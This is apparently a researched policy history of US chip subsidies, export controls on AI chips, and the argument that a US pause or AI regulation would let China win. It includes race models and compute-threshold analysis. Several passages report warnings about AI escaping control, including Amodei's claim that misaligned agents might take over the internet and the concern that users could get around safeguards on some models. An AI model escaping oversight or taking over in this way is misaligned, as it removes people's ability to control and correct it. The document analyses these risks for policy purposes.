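The Democratic figures for the Senate include independents who sit with the party. One of them, Bernie Sanders, was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against either Senate bill. In the final votes, 32 Republican senators and 187 Republican representatives opposed the Act. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat whose grandfather co-founded the chip company Qualcomm, voted "present".

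### The money and the conditions

Of the $52.7 billion, $39 billion was for building, expanding and equipping plants. At least $2 billion of that had to support older kinds of chips, and up to $6 billion could cover the cost of loans and loan guarantees. Another $11 billion was for research and development. The Pentagon received $2 billion, the State Department $500 million for work with allies, and the NSF $200 million to train workers. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25 percent of what they invested in plants and equipment.

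News reports often gave the Act's cost as $280 billion. Much of that was money for science that the Act authorised but did not appropriate, and later Congresses provided far less.

For ten years after an award, recipients may not expand production of chips more advanced than the 28-nanometre generation in China or other countries that the law treats as a concern, even with their own money. Without this limit, a company could take the subsidy for an American plant and spend the cash it saved on a Chinese one. Recipients may still expand plants for older chips in some circumstances, but the Commerce Department ruled that they may not add production lines that raise a plant's capacity by more than 10 percent. Chip companies, some of which already had large factories in China, supported the bill but disliked these limits.

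### How supporters built a majority

Officials pressed the national-security case in closed meetings. In April 2022 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Jake Sullivan told members of Congress from both parties that the United States made only 12 percent of the world's chips, according to the White House's *Readout of Congressional Briefing on National Security Impact of Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022).

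On July 13, while McConnell was blocking the bill, Schumer and Senator Maria Cantwell invited every senator to a classified briefing. About 60 came, half from each party, TIME reported. Raimondo briefed them for nearly two hours, along with the deputy defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. Several senators told Axios that the briefing had "spooked" them (*How the Senate's CHIPS-plus bill ballooned by billions*, 2022), and Raimondo called it one of the "turning points".

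The briefing's effect is hard to separate from that of Manchin's refusal, which became public the next day and removed McConnell's reason for blocking the bill. Much of the case was also already public. No American factory could make the most advanced processors, and only TSMC and Samsung could make them anywhere. Senators could see without secret intelligence that a war over Taiwan would disrupt the supply.

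A shortage of chips for cars made the problem visible to voters. Carmakers had cut their orders at the start of the pandemic, expecting to sell fewer cars. When demand recovered, makers of consumer electronics had taken the factory capacity, and carmakers had to reduce production. The shortage helped publicize the bill, though it was a poor argument for most of its contents. China had not caused it, and cars mainly use older chips, for which the Act reserved only $2 billion. New American plants also take about two and a half years to build, as Sargent and colleagues point out, so they could not have relieved the shortage quickly.

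Some members' states also stood to gain or lose chip factories. In January 2022 Intel announced a $20 billion investment near Columbus, Ohio, and made its full plans depend on the bill. In June it postponed the project because Congress had not acted. Days after McConnell halted the negotiations, France announced a new chip plant with European support, according to WTOP's *Bumps, bipartisanship in long fight for semiconductor bill* (2022). Cantwell told Republicans that they would soon be "buying chips in euros", as she recalled in GeekWire's *How Sen. Cantwell found bipartisan support for the historic CHIPS Act*. At least five of the 24 House Republicans who voted for the final bill came from Ohio, judging by the names in The Hill's *House passes chips and science bill, sending measure to Biden's desk*. Samsung was planning a $17 billion plant in Texas, Cornyn's state.

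The industry lobbied hard for the money. More than 100 chief executives signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill, and IBJ's *Bumps, bipartisanship in long fight for semiconductor bill* cites White House records of 85 meetings and events with companies and other interested groups. In November 2021 the Chinese embassy wrote to American executives, urging them to oppose the legislation and warning that they could lose business in China.

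### Objections from left and right

Sanders called the bill a "blank check" for profitable companies such as Intel and the memory-chip maker Micron (Roll Call, *Semiconductor, science bill passes Senate, heads to House*, 2022). In 2021 he had wanted the government to receive shares in the companies it helped. The Act instead barred recipients from spending the grants on dividends or share buybacks. The Commerce Department also required companies with awards above $150 million to share unusually high profits with the government. These conditions answered only part of Sanders's objection, because a company that builds a plant with public money has more of its own money left for shareholders.

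Supporters replied that companies would otherwise build in Asia or Europe, where other governments offered subsidies. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all announced American plants before the Act passed, which suggests that taxpayers paid for some investment that would have happened anyway. But Congress was already discussing subsidies when Samsung and Intel made their announcements, and companies may have been counting on the money.

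Many Republicans objected to industrial policy itself. Senator Pat Toomey argued in 2021 that the United States should respond by punishing China's bad behaviour and relying on its own entrepreneurs, "not by imitating Chinese central planning", according to TIME. House Republicans called the final bill "corporate welfare". Supporters answered that there was no free market in chips to protect, since China and other governments had subsidised their factories for years. They could also argue that a chip buyer choosing the cheapest supplier has little reason to consider what a war over Taiwan would cost the rest of the economy. That is a good argument for some subsidy, but it does not show that $39 billion was the right amount or that officials would choose the right plants.

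Some hawks thought the legislation was too soft on China. In 2021 Rubio proposed an amendment to keep grants from recipients with financial ties to China. The Senate set the amendment aside 55 to 40, and Rubio voted against the bill.

### Agreement on China and agreement on spending

In 2020, 96 senators supported the chip programme when it carried no funding. In 2022, only 64 voted to fund it. By then a Democrat was president and Republicans were less willing to give him a success before an election, but the cost clearly mattered too. Few of those who changed sides had become less worried about China. Gallagher, Rubio and Cotton, all China hawks, voted against the final bill.

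More Republicans therefore agreed on China than voted for the bill. Many Democrats would have supported factories, union construction wages and science funding without a foreign rival, so the vote probably overstates how much China mattered to Democrats. Concern about China had the most effect on a minority of Republicans, because it gave them a reason to accept a kind of spending that their party usually opposed. The Ohio votes suggest that it was not always their only reason.

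The House votes are especially hard to interpret. Manchin's announcement gave Republicans a reason unrelated to chips to oppose the chip bill, and some felt that Democrats had tricked them. Export controls avoided many of these difficulties because they required no large appropriation and the administration could impose them without a vote in Congress.

### The Act since 2022

By January 2025 the Biden administration had signed final awards worth more than $33 billion. Intel was due to receive up to $7.9 billion, TSMC $6.6 billion, Micron $6.2 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion, with payments depending on progress. TSMC's first Arizona plant was already making advanced chips, and in October 2025 it produced the first American-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A wafer is the silicon disc that factories cut into chips.

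Intel planned to start production at its Ohio project in 2025 and now expects to start in 2030 or 2031. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper estimated that the Act had created between 42,465 and 54,385 jobs, according to Mills (2026), in *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone*. The Commerce Department had projected more than 115,000.

Trump called the Act a "horrible, horrible thing" in a speech to Congress in March 2025 and asked the House speaker to get rid of it. He argued that tariffs would bring factories to the United States without subsidies. Congress kept the Act, and that July Republicans raised the tax credit for chip plants from 25 to 35 percent in their main tax law. Many of them had voted against creating the credit in 2022.

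The administration then began taking stakes in companies in exchange for subsidies. In August 2025 Trump announced that the government would take about 10 percent of Intel in return for roughly $11 billion in federal support. Young objected that the law was never meant to let the government take a major stake in a company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Sanders, who had proposed something similar in 2021, supported the deal.

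In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven more companies a combined $874 million from the Act's research money, again in return for minority stakes. The largest sum, up to $300 million, was for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. In October the government made final awards of up to $389 million to four firms for research on power chips and their materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). The stakes create a conflict of interest that Congress did not plan for, because the department that restricts chip sales to China now also manages public investments in companies that profit from selling chips abroad.

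## Chip export controls and the first agreement with safety advocates, 2022 to January 2025

On October 7, 2022, two months after President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, his administration imposed the widest American export controls in decades. The rules were meant to keep China from buying advanced AI chips or learning to make them. Hawks wanted the rules because they would slow a rival, and some safety advocates wanted them because they hoped control over chips would make advanced AI easier to govern.

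### What the October 2022 rules covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports of chips and chipmaking tools to China, as well as work by Americans that helped Chinese factories make advanced chips. The bureau justified the restrictions by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its citizens. It did not cite the danger that an AI system might itself go wrong.

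Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met both of two tests. The first was whether it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

The second test was a score for processing power, with a limit of 4,800. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked with. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers reached the limit exactly, as did one that performed 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the length kept a chip from scoring higher just because it worked with shorter, less precise numbers.

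BIS also requires exporters to use the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises. If a chip gets different scores at different number lengths, the highest score applies. For chips that can skip multiplications by zero, which raises their advertised speeds, exporters must use the speed without that shortcut.

Because many of these chips are made outside the United States, BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chips that depended on certain American technology or software, as it had done with chips for Huawei. It applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of buyers that face extra licence requirements. The 28 included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek and several national supercomputing centres. Exporters also needed a licence for many items if they knew the items would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer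 as a system of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion high-precision operations a second) that fits within 41,600 cubic feet.

In its controls on tools, BIS listed some advanced equipment and also required a licence for any other item under its authority that an exporter knew would help make advanced chips at a factory in China. Processors counted as advanced if they were made with 14- or 16-nanometre technology or a newer generation. BIS set separate limits for the two main kinds of memory chip.

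Americans also needed a licence to ship products to these factories, help ship them, or service equipment there, even if American export law didn't cover the products. Earlier rules had mostly applied only when a person knew that the work would contribute to a forbidden weapon. BIS argued that China had deliberately merged civilian and military industry, so an engineer often couldn't know where a chip would end up.

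Officials would deny most licence applications by default, but they would consider applications for factories in China case by case if the owners were from the United States or certain friendly countries. Foreign companies could keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere until April 2023. BIS expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year, nearly all of them for chips and computers.

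The controls on tools took effect at once, those on Americans' work five days later, and those on chips on October 21. Companies complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should have consulted them more and given them longer to prepare. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the tools and parts they needed.

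### Chips just below the limits

The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a designer could avoid it by slowing a chip's connection to other chips without changing the processor. Nvidia made versions of its chips for China that fell just below the limits, and customers could still train AI models on them.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Export Compliance Daily reported that the agency had concluded that chips below the old limits were still useful for training. According to National Law Review, the new rule dropped the connection speed test, kept the limit of 4,800, and added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small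 chips to match one restricted chip.

The revised rule has two tiers. The upper tier covers any chip that scores at least 4,800, and any that scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Five imaginary data-centre chips show how the two versions of the rule differ. All work with 16-bit numbers.

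| Design | Operations a second | Area | Score | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip, 600 GB/s connection | 320 trillion | 800 mm² | 5,120 | 6.4 | Licence needed | Upper tier |
| Same chip, 400 GB/s connection | 320 trillion | 800 mm² | 5,120 | 6.4 | Free | Upper tier |
| Half-size chip | 160 trillion | 400 mm² | 2,560 | 6.4 | Free | Upper tier |
| Full-size chip at half speed | 160 trillion | 800 mm² | 2,560 | 3.2 | Free | Lower tier |
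| Full-size chip, slower still | 140 trillion | 800 mm² | 2,240 | 2.8 | Free | Free |

As the last design shows, a manufacturer could still sell a large chip under the new rule if it slowed the chip down enough. The chip could have a fast connection and plenty of memory, because the rule no longer counted either. Nvidia reduced the performance of its H20 to meet export rules, and sales of that chip to China later led to a dispute.

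### Other countries and Chinese companies abroad

A Chinese company could also avoid the 2022 rule by putting its chips in another country. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send the chips, in any country, to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China. The bureau said that Chinese firms might otherwise set up data centres abroad and train their models there. The 2023 rule did not by itself prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in a data centre owned by someone else. The administration was still trying to deal with overseas data centres in November 2026.

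BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Unlike with China, officials would presume approval for exports to most of these countries, unless the buyer belonged to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo.

Companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the original rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed, but it simplified the calculation and published five new warning signs of a suspicious order. Its companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), also refined the controls on chipmaking tools. BIS was still correcting both rules the following spring, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). Frequent changes were hard on exporters, but a fixed rule would have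 been easier for chip designers to work around.

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on exports of model weights. Chinese access to weights would undercut the chip controls, but a licence requirement could do little to keep open-weight models from China. The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force.

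### Two reasons to control compute

Jake Sullivan gave the hawks' reason for chip export controls three weeks before the first rules came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most in the coming decade, and argued that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in the most important of them. CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* lists protecting American technology as one of the speech's four pillars, alongside investment in science and technical talent.

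This was a more ambitious aim than that of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which a year earlier had asked for a lead of at least two generations in chips. Under the commission's goal, the United States could sell older chips as it developed new ones, but seeking the largest possible lead meant considering whether each sale would help China.

In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that China has no meaningful separation between its military and civilian sectors, so civilian breakthroughs go directly to the armed forces. If that is right, a rule that forbids only military sales is nearly useless, and controls strong enough to affect the Chinese military will also affect ordinary Chinese companies.

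Safety advocates, by contrast, began with the problem that software and ideas are hard to regulate. Chips are physical objects with published specifications, and only a few factories can make the best ones. Governments can count them, find out who owns them and decide who may buy more. An American lead could also leave time for caution. If Chinese developers are a year behind, an American developer can spend some months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead.

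Both arguments support denying China the newest chips, but they support different rules for American companies. The controls of 2022 and 2023 did not limit how much compute an American lab could use or how quickly it could release a model, and hawks had no reason to want such limits. For a safety advocate, a lead over China is useful only if someone uses part of it to proceed more cautiously, which the chip rules did not require.

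Some advocates want to use compute to regulate domestic developers as well. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California safety bill that covered developers based on their training compute, starting at 10^26 operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold one-tenth as high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation than those of most rivals.

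The two groups would also disagree about large data centres in allied countries. A hawk can welcome one if it runs on American chips and excludes Chinese customers. Someone who worries about accidents has less reason to, because it may add another developer capable of building a dangerous model.

Hawks and safety advocates might disagree most about a treaty. Some safety proposals would have governments monitor every large computing cluster, including those in China. China would have to accept inspection and might want access to chips in return. Hawks who want the largest possible lead would see granting that access as giving away the main American advantage.

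### Whether the controls work

The export controls could reduce China's compute without holding back its AI. There is better evidence that they reduced its compute than that they held back its AI, because China's own factories make few AI chips.

Smuggling weakens that conclusion by an uncertain amount. The Institute for Progress estimated what the American lead in new compute would be with no exports and no smuggling. The Commerce Department's action against smugglers in November 2026 suggests that officials thought smuggling was large enough to matter, but it doesn't show how many chips got through.

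The number of chips needed to train a good model depends on how much compute the model requires. A chip at the 2022 processing limit would take about 3.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations, even at its full theoretical speed, so about 39,000 such chips could do it in 100 days. If a model needed only a tenth as much compute, about 3,900 chips would be enough, and a few large smuggling operations could make a difference.

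Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that the smaller numbers matter. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do.

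Kaplan compared three older Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. The later models had gained from reinforcement learning, a stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Radar Digital noted a similar pattern in OpenAI's models: o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Anthropic tested the models under different conditions, so small gaps in the scores mean little.

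Even if algorithms matter this much and can't be stopped at the border, chip controls may still slow progress, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They have to test many ideas, and most fail. Kaplan himself called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that money goes to serving customers, but a company that could make progress on algorithms alone would have little reason to spend so much.

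Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling compute alone would therefore speed up progress by about 37 percent (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). Tadepalli concludes that rules restricting research compute could be effective.

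The formula gives a rough idea of how much chip sales might help China. Suppose the two countries had equally good researchers, and the gap in their research compute matched the Institute for Progress's estimates of the gap in new compute. With 21 to 49 times less compute, Chinese labs would improve their algorithms at about a quarter to a sixth of the American pace. With unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200, the American compute advantage would fall below seven to one, and Chinese labs would improve their algorithms at more than 40 percent of the American pace.

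Those figures probably overstate the effect of the controls. If China had spent several years advancing at a quarter of the American pace, it should be years behind, but its best models are only months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers can learn from published American research and train their models on the outputs of American ones. They also bought many chips before the rules became strict, and they can rent others abroad. The exponents in the formula may also be wrong.

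Some algorithms also work better for developers with more compute. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. In his invented example, the design multiplies the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by four. If many real algorithms behave this way, a Chinese lab with less compute could read about an American discovery and still gain less from it than an American lab would. Davidson is writing about how fast AI could improve itself, and he doesn't estimate the effect on China.

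The evidence suggests that chip controls slow Chinese AI, but it can't establish by how much, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with unrestricted access to chips. The American decision to permit some sales from 2025 makes the effect even harder to measure in later years.

Cheaper training threatens the safety advocates' aims more than the hawks'. Hawks can be satisfied if China makes slower progress, but safety advocates who want to monitor every dangerous training run need the runs to be large enough to find. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and said that it had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation, as IT之家 reported.

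In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who study AI risk, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on checking compute (backslashN, 2026). The user cited one proposal that would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If capable models need much less compute, smaller clusters could become dangerous before anyone monitored them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had referred only to most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute.

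### Chinese self-reliance and the risk of tension

Critics have warned since 2022 that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers by removing their American competitors. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and had tried to keep the rules narrow. American chip companies also said that lower sales would leave them less money for research.

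The controls probably did increase demand for Chinese chips, since Chinese companies have little reason to choose weaker domestic products when they can buy from Nvidia. But the Chinese government would have built up the industry anyway. It had adopted its plan for self-reliance seven years before the rules and was already spending heavily on it. China also needed chipmaking tools to meet the new demand, and the United States restricted those on the same day as the chips. Jordan Schneider, then an analyst at the Rhodium Group, said in 2022 that rebuilding the supply chain without American technology would take hundreds of billions of dollars and an extraordinary amount of engineering talent.

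The tool controls are therefore the best answer to the objection about self-reliance, but they depend on other countries, because Japanese and Dutch companies make some of the most important machines. American restrictions achieve much less if China can buy equivalent machines from those companies. In 2022, BIS described its chip controls as unilateral and said it would replace them if allied countries agreed on common ones.

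A second objection is that the controls make conflict more likely and cooperation on safety less likely. Chinese leaders can reasonably see the controls as an attempt to limit China's whole economy, since American officials say they can't separate its civilian and military parts. Chinese developers may then be less willing to share information about dangerous models or to let foreigners inspect their data centres.

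Sullivan replies that the two governments can compete and still talk. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, he said the later Biden administration had tried to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. He thought this approach could work even with very powerful AI. Sullivan was defending his own policy, and a few years without a war are weak evidence that it was safe, but they show that strict chip controls and regular diplomacy can coexist. It is harder to know whether China would accept inspections while the controls remain, and the answer matters more to safety advocates than to hawks.

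## The argument that China will win if America pauses or regulates, 2023 to 2026

The export controls limited China's access to chips but left American developers free to work as fast as they liked. When safety advocates have asked for limits on the developers too, opponents have often replied that China would win. The full argument has four premises:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
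2. China will not slow down if the United States does.
3. A pause or new safety rules would slow American developers enough to matter.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of going fast.

Politicians usually talk about China's progress and determination but don't state the rest of the argument. Someone can agree that China is close and won't stop, and still support a rule that delays American companies by a few weeks.

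### The argument as a calculation

Let *a* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if the United States races, and *a′* the chance if it pauses. Let *w* and *w′* be the chances that China takes the lead in each case. *X* is the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the loss from a Chinese lead. Racing then has an expected loss of *aX + wC*, and pausing has one of *a′X + w′C*. A pause is worse only if

(*w′* − *w*)*C* > (*a* − *a′*)*X*

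The left side is the danger from China that a pause adds, and the right side is the danger of catastrophe that it removes.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6 percent but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 40 percent. The pause is then worse only if 0.30*C* is more than 0.04*X*, meaning that a catastrophe (*X*) would be less than 7.5 times as bad as a Chinese lead (*C*). Someone who thinks a catastrophe could kill everyone, and that the world could recover from a Chinese lead, would probably favour the pause. A hawk who expects a Chinese lead to end free government permanently might not.

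China's behaviour affects both sides of the formula. An AI system that escapes control in China could do as much harm as one that escapes in the United States, so China's racing may keep *a′* high. If *a′* is 9 percent, the pause is worse unless a catastrophe is at least 30 times as bad as a Chinese lead. The table keeps *a* and *w* at 10 percent and compares several policies, again with invented numbers.

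| Policy | *a′* | *w′* | Worse than racing only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pause | 6% | 40% | *X* is less than 7.5 times *C* |
| American pause, China's racing keeps most of the danger | 9% | 40% | *X* is less than 30 times *C* |
| American pause, China's racing keeps all of it | 10% | 40% | Always worse |
| American testing rule without a pause | 9% | 11% | *X* is less than *C* |
| Verified pause by both countries | 3% | 10% | Never worse |

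A good argument against an American pause may therefore be a poor one against a testing rule or a joint pause. The formula also simplifies by treating a lead as something a country either has or lacks, and by ignoring the possibility that a race could end in war.

### Models of AI races

Researchers have built more detailed models of the same choice. The best known is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In this model, competing teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, but safety work slows a team down. A number called enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that finishes safely. At an enmity of 1, a team considers such a loss as bad as disaster.

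If two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. Any more safety would tempt its rival to cut corners and overtake it. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.25 gives a 75 percent risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the risk to 50 percent. The model gives some support to both chip controls, which lengthen the lead, and diplomacy, which may reduce enmity. If the model is right, politicians also make a race more dangerous when they persuade each side that losing would be unbearable.

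*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An AGI that pursued aims its makers did not intend would harm the winner and loser alike. In this model, the shared loss cancels out of each player's decision, so players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This resembles the row of the table in which an American pause removes no danger.

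In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, a country that pauses and still wins avoids catastrophe, while one that races and wins has an 85 percent chance of avoiding it. A safe winner gets a payoff of 1, and a safe loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. Two equal countries that have both paused can each expect 1 minus half the advantage. If the advantage is below 0.3, this is more than the 0.85 expected from racing and winning, so neither country gains by breaking the pause, even if it would be certain to win.

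The same payoffs are less favourable to a country that pauses alone. Suppose a racing country would beat a paused one four times in five. The other country then does better to pause only if the winner's advantage is below about 0.12. Hawks generally think the advantage would be enormous, and on that assumption they have a reason to race under this model.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the hawks' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. It disputes these payoffs, arguing that advocates overestimate the gains from racing and overlook how racing provokes the rival.

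The case for regulation also depends on who bears the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who skip safety work move faster but suffer any disaster themselves. In the model, regulation helps only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race it can discourage useful risk-taking. The model fits an unreliable product better than a catastrophe that would also harm people outside the race.

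### From the pause letter to the fight over state laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, told the *Australian Financial Review* that a pause would "simply benefit China". John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said America's adversaries would not stop. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told senators it would be extremely hard to verify an international agreement.

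The letter had asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers, so Matheny's objection answered it more directly than Schmidt's. Chinese companies had nothing as good as GPT-4 at the time, and the United States would probably have kept its lead after a six-month pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different reason for rejecting the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra time would have helped little.

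In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, California's bill on safety testing, extended the argument from pauses to ordinary regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

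By 2025 the argument had powerful supporters in the White House and the industry. Transformer recounts that the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. According to Lawfare, Vance has also raised concerns about what would happen if America paused, and the race with China is central to the administration's deregulation, including its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

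In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, then tied the ban to federal broadband money. Supporters said that 50 sets of state rules would hold American companies back against China. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, many of them because the ban threatened laws protecting children and consumers.

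Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban from the bill, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition. Still, few Republicans had been willing to defend the ban by arguing that America needed it to beat China.

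Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that described the United States as in a race with its adversaries and called for a single national policy on AI. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress.

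### The safety resignations of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the posts, the first of which had 172 million views. Four days later, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities. He said that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet.

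Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask companies to stop training models. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed his proposal, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

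Trump called the companies' fears "a hoax" and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." David Sacks, who had left the White House, relied less on the argument about China. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its American competitors. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

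The administration had already delayed an American developer over a perceived security threat. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The administration had to use export control law, since no federal law dealt specifically with AI safety.

Democrats took the other side. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reported that Barack Obama and Kamala Harris demanded public oversight. More Democrats called for restrictions in November, after Axios revealed safety alarms inside the leading companies (Mills 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). In December Amodei said he would support a full pause only as part of a global freeze that included China and that outsiders could verify (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

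### How far behind China is

The best public estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released its weights in November. A single figure can mislead because the measured gap grows every day until a better open model appears.

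Other measurements show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In October it found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably better evidence, because developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident.

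These measurements leave out models that companies have not released, as well as China's closed models, some of which may be better than its open ones. Early reactions to a release are less reliable than these measurements. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts in July 2026 suggested Moonshot's Kimi K3 could cut the American lead to "weeks". Raschka later calculated that K3 had been 95 days behind at launch.

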